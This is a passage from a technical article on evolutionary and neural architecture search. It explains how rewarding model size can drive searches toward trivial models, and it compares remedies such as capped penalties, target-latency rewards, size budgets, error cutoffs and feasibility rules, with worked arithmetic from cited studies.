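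*CARS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem with neural networks, the "small model trap". The candidates share the weights of one large network, the SuperNet, and the search compares them while those weights are still being trained. At that stage, small networks were often more accurate as well as smaller, so they dominated larger networks that might have overtaken them in accuracy later. After 20 generations under NSGA-III, a newer relative of NSGA-II, the population contained only small networks. The search had lost the larger, potentially more accurate networks, though those that remained were not trivially small.

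### Populations of single-node programs

In genetic programming, a search can collapse completely to tiny programs. The search usually stores each program as a tree, in which every node is a function, a variable or a constant. The formula $x + 3$ has three nodes. Crossover exchanges branches between two trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Without parsimony pressure, which is selection in favour of smaller candidates, the trees tend to accumulate useless code.

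Badran and Rockett tried to reproduce a collapse that de Jong and Pollack had reported. Other researchers had cited that result as proof that Pareto selection was ineffective for controlling program size, but Badran and Rockett's own experience contradicted this conclusion. They used six-bit parity as their test problem, in which a program must work out whether the number of ones among six bits is odd or even. The search minimised both a program's errors and the number of nodes in its tree. In the main version, the 34 best-ranked trees out of 100 survived unchanged into the next generation, and crossover produced the other 66.

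Without mutation, the whole population turned into single-node trees. With one type of crossover, this took about ten generations. The result was the same in dozens of repeated runs and on four standard classification datasets, three medical and one about types of glass.

Single-node trees appear when crossover replaces an entire tree with a single leaf from another. They rank highly because nothing is smaller, so they are likely to become parents. Two single-node parents can only produce single-node offspring, so once such trees make up the whole population, crossover alone cannot produce anything larger.

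Parity is a particularly hard case because changing any one bit changes the correct answer. A program that ignores even one of the six bits is wrong on exactly half of the 64 possible inputs. Badran and Rockett's functions each combine two values, so a tree that reads all six bits needs six leaves and five functions, or 11 nodes. Every tree with 3 to 9 nodes makes as many errors as a single-node tree, which dominates it because it is smaller. The search therefore gets no reward for growing a tree until it has at least 11 nodes.

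The gap is rarely this wide for networks, since one more hidden unit often helps a little by itself. But if the extra unit only helps after longer training, or together with an extra layer, a size-weighted search can reject each step before reaching the combination that works.

De Jong and Pollack had concluded that a search needs an explicit mechanism for keeping its population diverse. Badran and Rockett noticed that the experiment behind this conclusion had introduced such a mechanism and mutation at the same time, so they tested mutation alone, applying it after every crossover. Mutation prevented the collapse in all eight versions of the search, which differed in how they replaced the population and in their types of crossover and mutation. A few single-node trees from the starting population survived, but they never made up more than about 10% of the population.

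Further tests by Badran and Rockett showed that mutation at the root of the tree prevented the collapse. The population collapsed again when they allowed mutation everywhere except at the root, but not when they allowed it only at the root. In one version of the search, mutating the root replaces the whole tree with a random full tree of depth 7, which has 127 nodes if depth counts the levels. A single mutation can therefore cross the entire gap in the parity problem.

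The protection weakened when mutation was less frequent. At mutation probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, part of the population still collapsed into single nodes, and this part was larger at the lower probabilities.

Badran and Rockett also tried forbidding small trees. Without mutation, the population collapsed to whatever minimum depth they had set. A minimum size therefore works as a safeguard only if models of that size are good enough to use. The narrow search space in *MnasNet* meets this condition.

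Collapse is easy to miss in averages over many runs. When genetic programming uses an explicit size penalty, poor average results can come from some populations failing outright while others succeed. A designer can watch for this by looking at each run separately and tracking the covariance between size and accuracy within the population, which appears in the formula above. This covariance only partly predicts whether a population will fail.

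### Why small parents rarely produce better offspring

Mutation doesn't always limit the spread of small programs. Liu and colleagues used NSGA-II with both crossover and mutation to search for formulas that fit the Airfoil dataset. They ran it 30 times with a population of 500. Small formulas took over most of the population in the early generations. Slightly larger ones appeared later, but formulas with more than 20 nodes hardly ever did, and single-node formulas still made up more than 30% of the population.

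That share is much higher than the 10% or less that Badran and Rockett saw when they mutated every offspring. Less frequent mutation may explain part of the difference, given what happened when they reduced it, but the two searches also selected candidates differently. Total collapse and a lasting surplus of tiny candidates seem to be separate problems, so fixing the first may not fix the second.

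Liu and colleagues suspected that small formulas rarely produce accurate offspring. They couldn't test this inside NSGA-II because it produced too few large formulas to measure. Instead, they repeatedly ran a search that rewarded accuracy alone, under different size limits, and collected the best formulas of each size. They then produced offspring from random parents in each size group and counted how many would rank among the most accurate 10% of all the formulas collected.

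Larger parents were more likely to produce such offspring, through both mutation and crossover. In crossover, one parent received a branch from a second formula, the donor. The receiving parent had to be fairly large for a good chance of success, but the donor could be any size.

Liu and colleagues found the same general trend whether they judged each offspring against a fixed standard or against its own parent. The comparison with the parent matters because larger parents were probably more accurate to begin with, which would make it easier for their offspring to reach a fixed standard. The trend also held for a second dataset and for formulas from earlier generations.

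This makes the takeover by small formulas more harmful to the search. They occupy places in the population and also use up breeding attempts that would be more likely to produce progress with larger parents. The same is plausibly true of networks, but these experiments don't show it. A search that starts from random networks and trains each one from scratch is probably at greater risk than ECToNAS, whose offspring inherit trained weights.

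### Keeping larger candidates in the population

One way to slow the drift is to limit how many small candidates survive. Liu and colleagues built a version of NSGA-II, called evoNSGA-II, that tracks how often parents of each size produce offspring more accurate than the current population's median. It uses that record to limit how many candidates of that size survive. evoNSGA-II matched or beat seven existing methods in almost every comparison across ten datasets.

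Some earlier methods gave duplicates the lowest priority for survival. Liu and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily best, because several copies of a good parent can be useful. Removing similar candidates can also come too late. Badran and Rockett tested SPEA2, an algorithm that keeps an archive of good candidates and, once the archive is full, thins out those that are close together. Without mutation, the share of single-node trees still stabilised at about half of the archive. The archive's 100 places typically held only about five different trees, because copies had filled it before the thinning began.

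A designer can also change how much size matters during the search, and Liu and colleagues describe two earlier methods that do this. The first shifts the emphasis from size to accuracy on a fixed schedule. The second adjusts the balance as it goes, giving accuracy more weight when small candidates outnumber accurate ones. By the arithmetic above, a size reward has the most influence when accuracies are nearly equal, so it makes sense to reduce it at the start of a search.

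For networks, Yang and colleagues rank the population twice, first by accuracy and size as before, and then by size and how quickly accuracy is rising. The second ranking makes some allowance for the networks being only half-trained. The next generation takes the best candidates from both rankings, which protects large networks that are slow to learn. After 20 generations, the population still covered a wide range of sizes.

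Luke and Panait proposed another approach, which compares candidates on performance and uses size only to break ties. A trivial model can't beat one that performs better under this rule, but as Badran and Rockett point out, size hardly affects selection if few candidates tie.

*Evolutionary Neural AutoML for Deep Learning* (2019) describes a similar approach for neural networks. Its system, LEAF, optimizes performance as its first objective and size as its second. Performance improved first, and size began to fall only when performance was levelling off. LEAF reached the same final performance as a version without the size objective, in less time. One of its networks had 125,000 parameters, far fewer than similarly good networks from the other version, mostly because it used a complex building block twice instead of four times.

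Selecting for size from the start can also work if the search maintains variety. *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods* (De Jong, Watson and Pollack, 2001) made diversity an objective alongside small size, and kept only candidates that no other candidate dominated. The search solved three-, four- and five-bit parity problems efficiently and found what the researchers believed were the smallest correct programs. So a search that favours small programs doesn't have to end with useless ones, even on parity, where small steps towards a solution don't raise fitness.

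### Shrinking without a size reward

A search can also remove most of a model's parameters when size isn't part of the score. The best-known example is DARTS, which chooses a network's structure using gradients, the same signals that train its weights. It trains one large network containing all the possible operations, each with an adjustable strength, and removes the weak ones at the end. Yang and colleagues write that the options at each point include convolution, pooling, passing the input through unchanged and having no connection.

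A skip connection, the option that passes its input through unchanged, has no parameters. DARTS often settles on networks that consist largely of skip connections and perform badly, particularly in long searches. A common explanation is that skip connections help the large network to train early on, when the convolutions are still poorly trained. In this account, the strengths of the skip connections grow first, and the search then removes the convolutions before they are trained well enough to be judged fairly.

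Tiny networks from a size-weighted search are therefore not proof that the size term caused them. Brief training can have the same effect, as *DC-NAS* describes, and so can a fault in how the search compares operations. A direct test is to repeat the search several times with the size weight at zero and everything else unchanged. If the networks still shrink, there is another cause, and lowering the size weight is unlikely to be enough. In ECToNAS, the accuracy-only searches did not shrink the networks, so the size term was the cause.

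## Changing the score so that extreme smallness stops paying

When the size term is shrinking the networks, a designer can change the term's shape as well as its weight. The new score should give a network little or no benefit for shrinking below the size the designer needs. Several scores do this without any limit on error.

### Penalising only excess size

Glybovets and Medvid (2025), in *MorphoNAS*, evolve small networks that balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The search multiplies each network's task fitness by

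$$P = 0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-\lambda \max(0,\,N-50)},$$

where $N$ is the number of connections and $\lambda$ makes $P$ equal to 0.9 at 1,000 connections. A network with up to 50 connections keeps its full task fitness. Larger networks lose some of it, but never more than a fifth.

A trivial model gets no bonus for being tiny. To outrank a working network, it needs more than 80% of that network's task fitness. If task fitness were accuracy, a model at chance level could not outrank a 95% accurate network on a task with two or ten equally common classes. But a trivial model could outrank a working network if 95% of the examples belonged to one class. Always predicting that class would score 0.95, and a network with 97% accuracy would score lower than that at about 200 connections.

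Glybovets and Medvid ran the search with and without the penalty. Without it, 89% of runs ended with 100 neurons, the most the system could grow, and 8% with eight or fewer. With the penalty, 78% ended with eight or fewer, and these small networks balanced the pole perfectly. The most common sizes were six neurons (39% of runs) and seven (33%). Six is the minimum, because the task has four inputs and two outputs and the search gives any smaller network a score of zero. A network of seven neurons can have at most 49 connections, so the penalty never applies to it, which may be why so many runs ended at that size.

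This was an easy test for the score, however. In 94 of the 100 runs without the penalty, the starting population already contained a perfect controller, so useless networks had little chance of taking over.

Orr and Martin (2011), in *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks*, use a similar rule for networks of simple logic gates, based on a design that Alan Turing described in 1948. Their score is a cost, so lower is better. Up to a size limit of $u$ nodes, the cost is $d$, the average fraction of output bits that are wrong. For a larger network with $n$ nodes, it is

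$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,(n-u+1)\}.$$

Orr and Martin set the size limit to match the largest network allowed in the starting population. A network five nodes over the limit has three times the cost of a smaller one with the same error.

One of Orr and Martin's tasks is to reproduce the input bits. A constant answer gets half of the bits wrong and scores 0.5, where lower is better. A network with 10% of its bits wrong scores 0.1 within the size limit, and ranks below the constant answer only once it is at least ten nodes over. A perfect network scores zero at any size, because the penalty multiplies an error of zero. This suited their search for exact solutions, but the penalty does nothing to keep a perfect network small.

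Both rules stop the early drift towards tiny models as long as the starting networks are within the free range, because networks that all perform at chance level then gain nothing by being smaller. However, neither rule rewards removing waste within that range. Some of Orr and Martin's correct networks contained nodes that contributed nothing to the output, though they suggest such nodes might be useful as intermediate steps in the search.

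### Aiming at a target size

A score can also penalise networks for being too small. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* presents TuNAS, a search system from Google whose reward is highest at a chosen response time:

$$r = A + \beta\left|\frac{L}{T}-1\right|.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $L$ is latency, $T$ is the target latency and $\beta$ is negative. The same formula would work with parameter counts.

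A trivial model that responds almost instantly is as far from the target time as a network that takes twice the target. Its reward is its accuracy minus $|\beta|$, so it ranks below any more accurate network that meets the target, whatever $\beta$ is. It could score higher than a more accurate network only if that network took more than twice the target time. With $\beta = -0.1$ and ten equally common classes, a 95% accurate network would have to take more than 10.5 times the target to score below the trivial model.

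The engineers designed the TuNAS reward to hit a latency target precisely, not to keep out trivial models. They compared it with *MnasNet*'s reward, the product of accuracy and a power of latency, with a target of 84 milliseconds. Networks found with the TuNAS reward averaged 84.1 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Those found with *MnasNet*'s reward averaged 79.5, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Test accuracy was nearly the same, at 75.0% and 74.8%. The TuNAS reward also removed the need to repeat searches with different exponents.

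*MnasNet*'s other reward penalises networks slower than the target and gives no credit for beating it. The best network should therefore be just fast enough, but the TuNAS engineers found that a heavy penalty led to faster ones. The search uses a controller that learns a probability for each design option and samples networks from those probabilities. If the sampled networks average just below the target latency, some will exceed it and incur the penalty, so a lower average gives a higher reward. With a target of about 85 milliseconds, the controller drew networks of about 75.

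With the two-sided reward, the networks that the controller sampled had the right latency on average, but the final network, which combines the most probable options, could be 8 milliseconds or more away from that average. At $\beta = -0.05$, the average was 84.2 milliseconds and the final network took 75.8. The engineers dealt with this by raising the controller's learning rate tenfold during the search. The penalty also has to be strong enough to keep the average near the target. At $\beta = -0.01$, the average was 134 milliseconds.

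The reward relies on larger networks usually being more accurate. A network that reaches the same accuracy in half the target time loses five percentage points at $\beta = -0.1$. That is reasonable for someone who has a fixed time slot and no use for finishing early, but wrong for anyone who wants the smallest network that works.

### A fixed bad score for broken networks

Ashok, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017), in *N2N Learning*, start from a large trained network, the teacher, and learn which layers to remove and how far to narrow the rest. The reward for the smaller network is

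$$R = C(2-C)\,\frac{A}{A_{\text{teacher}}},$$

where $C$ is the fraction of the teacher's parameters that the search has removed. If $s$ is the fraction that remains, then $C(2-C) = 1 - s^2$, so the reward for shrinking levels off. Going from half the teacher's size to a quarter raises this factor from 0.75 to 0.94. Going from 1% to nothing raises it by only 0.0001.

If the teacher is 95% accurate on ten equal classes, a nearly empty network at chance level scores about 0.11, and a half-size network that keeps the teacher's accuracy scores 0.75. An unchanged copy of the teacher scores 0, so even the chance-level network outranks it. On data where one class makes up 95% of the examples, a network with 97% accuracy has to be smaller than about 14% of the teacher's size to outrank a nearly empty network that always predicts that class.

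Ashok and colleagues chose this formula over the simpler product of accuracy and compression, which treats the two symmetrically. With the simpler product, a network that matches the teacher's accuracy at 25% compression ties with one that has a quarter of that accuracy at nearly 100% compression. With their formula, the accurate network scores 0.44 and the inaccurate one 0.25.

The search also gives a fixed reward of −1 to networks that Ashok and colleagues call degenerate. These include empty networks, networks with mismatched layers, and networks whose final layers would be too large to train practically. These faults are all structural, so a network that can be trained but never beats chance still earns a positive reward. NeuroGENESYS's structural check also let such networks through.

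The rule took effect in one experiment with a 19-layer teacher, where an untrained search produced so many degenerate networks that its average reward over the first ten rounds was −0.07.

The reward also allows substantial losses of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the search cut one teacher from 11.2 million parameters to 2.4 million, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.0%. An intermediate network with 4.8 million parameters had 69.6%. By these final accuracies, the smallest network earns 0.90 and the intermediate one 0.79. (The search itself measured accuracy after only five passes through the data.)

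Ashok and colleagues also use the −1 to enforce a size limit. With a limit of one million parameters, the search reduced a teacher model from 20.2 million parameters to 573,000, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.0% to 90.8%. They suggest introducing the penalty gradually, because a sudden one can make the search explore less. They write that the same method could enforce a minimum accuracy, but their constrained experiments limit only size.

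### Leaving size out of the score

EPNet, an evolutionary system, ranks networks by validation error alone and encourages small networks through the order in which it tries changes. *On Comparison between Evolutionary Programming Network based Learning and Novel Evolution Strategy* (Azad, Islam and Hashem, 2013) describes the procedure. When training stops reducing a network's error, the program deletes a few hidden units and briefly trains the smaller network, which replaces the worst network in the population if it is better. Otherwise the program tries deleting connections, and it adds connections or units only if that fails too.

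Azad and colleagues point out that this means the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for size by trial and error. A trivial model can survive for a while in a poor population, but it can't outrank a network with lower error.

The designer has little control over the final size, though. Azad and colleagues ran EPNet 30 times on each of three medical datasets. On the diabetes data, the networks started with two to eight hidden units and ended with an average of 3.9, so they shrank slightly. On the other two datasets, the final average was slightly above the middle of the starting range: 2.4 for breast cancer, where networks started with one to three units, and 4.3 for heart disease, where they started with three to five. Azad and colleagues did not compare this with a search that tries additions first, so we can't tell how much the order matters.

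The networks were useful, at least on the diabetes data, where EPNet's test error was 24%. Always giving the most common answer would be wrong for about 35% of the patients in the full dataset.

### Size budgets

A search with a size budget maximises accuracy among the networks that fit the budget. *An affordable hardware-aware neural architecture search for deploying convolutional neural networks* (2026) and *Running hardware-aware neural architecture search on embedded devices under 512MB of RAM* (2026) describe two closely related systems for microcontrollers that use this rule. Both set upper limits on working memory, flash storage and the number of multiply-and-add operations. They also limit the search's own memory use so that it can run on a small computer. A network within the limits is scored only on its accuracy, so making a trivial model even smaller does not raise its score.

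The limits can come from the hardware. *MARCO* (2025), which also searches for models to run on small devices, takes them from the chip's public datasheet. The eight boards in *ENAS* have between 20 kilobytes and one megabyte of working memory.

A budget protects against trivial models only if the score inside it doesn't bring the problem back. *ENAS* states its goal as maximising accuracy within the limits, but it ranks the networks that fit by

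$$0.80A + 0.15E + 0.05H.$$

$E$ is an efficiency score that rises towards 1 as the network uses less of its allowance, and $H$ is 1 if the network uses at most 80% of every limit and 0 otherwise.

One task is to detect whether a photograph contains a person. If half of the photographs do, a trivial model that used almost no resources would score up to $0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60$. A network with 73% accuracy that used all the resources allowed would score lower, at 0.584. If it used half of each limit instead, it would score 0.709.

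*ENAS* has a partial safeguard. It discards the less accurate half of the candidates before it uses this score to choose parents for the next round. In the published algorithm, the final choice uses the full score without that filter. The engineers had also raised the weight on accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80, partly to stop efficiency from dominating when accuracies were close. The networks did not collapse in practice. On the person-detection task, they were on average only 0.79 percentage points less accurate than the baseline system's.

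The budget also has to measure what limits deployment. *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* reports that only 9 of 16 networks selected by operation count fit on the board with the least memory. A parameter limit could fail in the same way.

Even a correct budget doesn't guarantee a useful network. If no network within the budget can do the task, the search still returns the most accurate one it found.

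### Capping each part of the score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, limit how much any one measure can contribute. Their system, ASI-ARCH, uses language models to propose and test new designs for language models. Its fitness is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right].$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, in training loss and benchmark results. $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1. $J$ is a language model's rating, also between 0 and 1, of complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. There is no term for size, so being small can help a network only through this rating.

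Capping each term keeps a trivial model far down the ranking. Its first two terms would be close to zero, so it would score at most about 0.33 even with a perfect rating. A design that matches DeltaNet gets 0.5 for each of the first two terms and 0.44 for the third, an average of 0.48. The same arithmetic would apply if $J$ rewarded small size.

But the sigmoid also caps the reward for performance. After about 900 of the 1,773 experiments, the fitness of the best 50 designs began to rise more slowly, although their losses and benchmark results were still improving. The sigmoid turned those gains into ever smaller increases in fitness, which gave the language model's rating more influence. Xu and colleagues intended this because they wanted the later search to explore more varied designs. They repeated the search twice, but for only 120 results each, too few to show whether the slowdown would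 recur.

If the third term rewarded small size, the same effect would gradually shift the search from improving performance to shrinking the network. The result would probably not be a trivial model, because a model that fell far below the baseline would lose nearly two thirds of the maximum score. But a network well above the baseline could give up some performance with very little loss of fitness, and a designer who watched only the fitness would hardly notice.

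### What the designer has to know

The table shows how large or slow a useful network must be before a tiny network at chance level outranks it. As in the earlier comparison of scores, the useful network is 95% accurate in the first two columns and 97% accurate in the third. The figures are calculated from the formulas, using accuracy as the measure of performance.

| Score | Ten equal classes | Two equal classes | One class with 95% |
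|---|---|---|---|
| Capped penalty (Glybovets and Medvid) | never | never | about 200 connections |
| Penalty above a limit (Orr and Martin) | 36 nodes over | 20 nodes over | 3 nodes over |
| Two-sided target with $\beta = -0.1$ (TuNAS) | 10.5 times the target | 6.5 times the target | 2.2 times the target |
| Levelling-off reward (Ashok and colleagues) | 95% of the teacher's size | 69% | 14% |
| Accuracy alone, within a size budget | never | never | never |

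The size budget is the safest of these, but it needs a known hardware limit. Someone designing for a particular chip has one, but someone who wants a network that runs on many devices, or just uses fewer resources, may not, and any limit they pick will be partly arbitrary. If the limit is too generous, the score doesn't reward the search for finding a much smaller network that would have worked.

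A weighted score needs no limit, but the designer must be able to justify the rate at which it trades accuracy for size. *MnasNet* based its rate on how much accuracy usually rose when latency doubled. Few designers have a figure like that before they start, and a rate that is sensible for moderate changes in size can still be wrong for an extremely small network.

Often the designer knows how many mistakes are acceptable and wants the smallest network that makes no more than that. Laredo and colleagues had a similar goal, a small network with more than 95% accuracy. An error cutoff excludes networks that make too many mistakes, so the search can minimise size among the rest.

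## The error cutoff: how it works and where to set it

An error cutoff is a hard limit on validation error. A search with a cutoff handles each candidate in four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Measure its error on the validation set.
3. Reject it if the error is above the cutoff, however small the network is.
4. Rank the remaining networks by size alone or by a size-weighted score.

If the search ranks by size alone, it is trying to solve

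$$\min_m P(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(m) \le E_{\max},$$

where $P(m)$ is the parameter count of network $m$, $E(m)$ is its validation error and $E_{\max}$ is the cutoff. A size budget swaps the two roles, limiting size and minimising error.

When the cutoff is below the trivial baseline, a trivial model fails at the third step, so its size never counts. The designer can then use size weights that would otherwise let such a model win, as long as the measured error is accurate.

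A search with an error cutoff usually has to train the networks it rejects. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Reinforced Evolution in Mobile Neural Architecture Search*, point out that a program can count a network's parameters and operations before training, and skip any network that breaks the limits on them. To learn how well the network performs, the program has to train it or predict its performance.

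### What happens to rejected candidates

The simplest option is to discard models that miss the cutoff. *DPP-Net* (2018) describes a search that removes every candidate that misses a hard requirement. The search treats softer requirements as objectives and chooses among the remaining models by Pareto selection.

A program can also keep a rejected candidate but give it a fixed bad score. Hsu, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *MONAS*, use a controller that proposes image networks one setting at a time and learns from the reward that each network earns. In one experiment the reward was

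$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{energy} & \text{if accuracy} > 0.85, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with energy use scaled to run from 0 to 1. The task was CIFAR-10. Of the 600 networks that the controller proposed, 498 were at least 85% accurate. This reward favours low energy use, but a designer could replace energy with parameter count.

In this type of search, the program adjusts the controller in proportion to the reward, so a network that scores zero doesn't change it. The controller learns only from networks that pass the cutoff, and if none pass, it can't improve. In a larger search with a limit on arithmetic operations, Hsu and colleagues gave networks that exceeded the limit a negative reward, which makes the controller less likely to propose similar ones.

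The fixed score given to rejected networks also has to be worse than any score a useful network can get. In ECToNAS, a network that is an unchanged copy of its parent scores −0.5 at the middle setting, so a rejected network with a score of zero would outrank it. In Automatic Model Selection, where lower is better, zero would be the best possible score.

Some searches assign the fixed score based on a candidate's structure. *Evolving Multi-Channel Confidence-Aware Activation Functions for Missing Data with Channel Propagation* (2026) describes a search for activation functions, the formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs. The score combines validation accuracy with penalties for the formula's size and depth, but any formula that is just a single variable or constant gets zero. The program can assign that zero without training a network, which saves time in a run of 3,000 candidates.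 However, a longer formula that is just as useless keeps its ordinary score.

Discarding candidates and giving them all the same score share a weakness. While every candidate fails, the search has nothing to tell it which failures are closest to passing. Deb's feasibility rules, named after the computer scientist Kalyanmoy Deb, avoid this problem. Applied to an error cutoff, they compare two candidates as follows:

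- If both pass, the smaller one wins, or the one with the better weighted score.
- If only one passes, it wins.
- If neither passes, the one with the lower error wins.

Suppose the cutoff is 10% and the first three networks have errors of 90%, 60% and 30%. A fixed worst score makes them equal, whereas Deb's rules rank the 30% network first. Size gives no advantage until two networks pass, so a size reward can't cause the early drift towards tiny models described earlier. (Brief training can still cause it.)

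Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto-aware Neural Architecture Generation for Diverse Computational Budgets*, use rules with the same structure, but with a limit on response time. If both networks are within the limit, the more accurate one wins. Otherwise, the faster one wins.

A threshold can also apply to the population as a whole. *NERO-Net* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for image networks that resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. The score counts only ordinary accuracy until the population's average reaches a threshold, and then it also counts accuracy on altered images. In preliminary runs, the search had occasionally converged on networks that gave the same answer for almost every image. Altering an image can't change a constant answer, so such networks have an advantage on altered images, much as a trivial model has an advantage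 on size.

A designer could introduce a size term in the same way, once the average network works. This would protect the early generations, but a single trivial model could still win after the switch if the weights allowed it. The search would therefore also need a cutoff for individual networks.

### Margins instead of a fixed limit

The R package *GAparsimony* uses a softer rule. It sorts models by validation error, then puts the less complex models first among those with nearly equal errors. The user decides how close two errors must be to count as nearly equal. The package doesn't need to reject any models, because a simple model can overtake only models that are about as accurate.

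One example in the package's documentation classifies sonar readings with up to 60 input features. The score is kappa, which measures agreement with the correct answers beyond what chance would produce, and the margin is 0.001. The highest validation score in the run was 0.8564, from a model with 25 features. The program selected a model with 24 features and a score of 0.8555. Both models scored 0.8523 on the test set.

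A second example predicts house prices, with a margin of 0.01. The selected model was slightly simpler than the best model in the run and had a validation error of 3.084, compared with 3.077. On the test set, their errors were 3.025 and 2.937. That gap is about 12 times the gap on the validation set, although with only 99 test examples it may be due to chance. The margin limits only the accuracy lost on the validation set, so the loss on new data can be larger.

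Margins are weakest at the start of a search. If every model performs at chance level, their scores are nearly equal, and the rule ranks the simplest first. The documentation's examples make an early collapse less likely by starting with about 90% of the features switched on. They also give a model with no features a score of minus infinity.

*Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (de Lambilly and Duffner, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide which version of a network to save. The network repeatedly gains and loses connections during training. After each pass through the data, the program saves the current version if it is more accurate, or if it has fewer connections and about the same accuracy (within 0.25 percentage points on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

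The saved networks were small and accurate, averaging 99.44% on the MNIST test set with about 6,200 weights and 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with about 158,000. But a small tolerance in accuracy can allow a large relative increase in error. An MNIST network that is 99.44% accurate has an error of 0.56%, so losing another 0.25 points of accuracy would mean about 45% more mistakes.

Small drops in accuracy can also add up, depending on which earlier version the program uses for comparison. If it compares each version with the last one saved, accuracy on CIFAR-10 could fall by almost five points over ten saves. Comparing with the highest accuracy so far would keep the total drop below half a point. De Lambilly and Duffner's statement of the rule could mean either.

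### How the cutoff decides the accuracy

A fixed cutoff removes trivial models, but a strong size reward then pushes the search towards the least accurate networks that pass. In the gravitational-wave example with equal weights, the empty model scored 0.750 and a half-size network with 95% accuracy scored 0.725. A 10% error cutoff removes the empty model, so the half-size network wins if there are no other candidates.

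Now add a network with 90.1% accuracy and 5% of the starting size. It barely passes the cutoff, and its score is

$$0.5 \times 0.901 + 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.926.$$

The half-size network is 4.9 points more accurate, which is worth only 0.0245. The smaller network gains 0.225 from its size.

The next table adds two more hypothetical networks, one with 80% accuracy at 2% of the starting size and one with 93% accuracy at 20%. It shows which of the five wins at each cutoff.

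| Cutoff | Ranked by size alone | Ranked by the equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Empty model, 50% accurate | 5% of the size, 90.1% accurate |
| 25% | 2% of the size, 80% accurate | 5% of the size, 90.1% accurate |
| 10% | 5% of the size, 90.1% accurate | 5% of the size, 90.1% accurate |
| 7% | 20% of the size, 93% accurate | 20% of the size, 93% accurate |
| 5% | Half the size, 95% accurate | Half the size, 95% accurate |

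At cutoffs of 10% or lower, both rankings pick the least accurate network that passes. Tightening the cutoff from 10% to 7% makes the winner about three points more accurate and four times larger. A designer who sets the cutoff at 10% because that is the worst tolerable error, but hopes for a lower one, will probably get about 10%. Entries in contests with an accuracy limit also cluster at the limit, as a later section shows.

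With the much lighter size reward that Deighan and colleagues used, the half-size network has the best fitness at every cutoff in the table. The cutoff is then only a safeguard, and the fitness weights determine the accuracy.

The first two rows also show that a cutoff doesn't always change the result. Under the equally weighted score, the 5% network beats the empty model even without a cutoff. The cutoff matters if the search hasn't found that network yet, or never does.

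Laredo and colleagues evolved digit recognisers and aimed for more than 95% accuracy, which corresponds to an error cutoff of 5%. With either the middle or the heaviest size weight, that cutoff would have selected the network that ranked fourth on cost.

### Setting the level

The cutoff has to be below the trivial baseline to keep out trivial models, so the designer should work out that baseline first. A cutoff below the baseline can still accept poor models. With ten equally common classes, the baseline is 90% error, and a cutoff of 50% rejects every constant answer but accepts networks that are wrong half the time.

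An existing model can provide a more demanding reference. If the current model has an error of 3% and the designer can accept a third more mistakes, the cutoff is 4%. The designer can also take the trivial baseline into account by writing

$$E_{\max} = E_{\text{ref}} + s\,(E_0 - E_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $E_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's error, $E_0$ is the trivial baseline and $s$ is the share of the gap between them that the designer is willing to give up. Suppose the reference model has an error of 3% and $s$ is 0.05. The cutoff is then about 7.4% if the baseline is 90%, but only 3.1% if the baseline is 5%.

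A reference model is particularly useful when almost any model can beat a constant answer. Chu and colleagues searched for networks that enlarge small images. A network that ignored its input would produce the same picture every time, which would be very easy to beat. A better reference is ordinary interpolation, which enlarges images without trained parameters, or an established small network such as FSRCNN. FSRCNN has 12,000 parameters and scores 37.00 on a standard set of images, where a higher score means a closer match to the original. The smallest network that Chu and colleagues highlight has 25,000 parameters and scores 37.06, so it would have just passed a cutoff set at FSRCNN's level.

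If the designer has no reference, the limit can depend on the best models the search finds. *Representing Camera Response Function by a Single Latent Variable* (2022) gives a simple version. The program estimates the accuracy of every network in the search space, keeps the $M$ most accurate and returns the least complex of those. If $M$ covers the whole search space, the program returns the least complex network regardless of its accuracy. If fewer than $M$ networks are good, the shortlist can include a useless one, which the program returns if it is the least complex.

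A limit tied to the best model's error tightens as the search improves. With a two-point margin, the limit is 42% when the best error is 40%, and 7% when the best error is 5%. One lucky measurement can therefore make the limit too strict for all the other models. The designer can combine the relative limit with a fixed cutoff below the trivial baseline's error, so that trivial models don't pass when the early population is poor.

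Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta knowledge assisted Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, use a moving limit to decide which networks get full training. The program trains candidates briefly, predicts their errors and goes on to full training only if the predicted error is within the limit. The limit is

$$H = 1 - kA - (1-k)\,\frac{10^6}{P},$$

where $A$ is the estimated accuracy, $P$ is the parameter count and $k$ measures how well early rankings predict later ones. On CIFAR-10, $k$ was about 0.8.

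Because the formula includes size, the limit falls as the network shrinks, even if accuracy stays the same. At 80% accuracy and $k = 0.8$, the limit is 0.31 for a network with 4 million parameters and 0.16 for one with a million. With 400,000 parameters it is −0.14, which no network can meet because error can't be negative. Li and colleagues also score networks on how close they are to a target size, so their search favors networks near that size over much smaller ones. Anyone searching for networks small enough for a microcontroller would have to change the formula.

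### When one class dominates

Suppose 95% of the validation examples belong to one class. A model that always predicts that class has an error of 5%, so it passes a 10% cutoff, and a search that then ranks by size will select it. A margin rule, which accepts any model whose error is close enough to the best model's, can fail in the same way. If the best network has an error of 3%, the constant model is only two percentage points worse, so a three-point margin would accept it.

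Lowering the cutoff on overall error below 5% removes a model that always answers "healthy", but it can also remove useful networks. The table shows three hypothetical models tested on 1,000 medical scans, 950 of healthy patients and 50 of ill ones.

| Model | Overall error | Error on healthy patients | Error on ill patients | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
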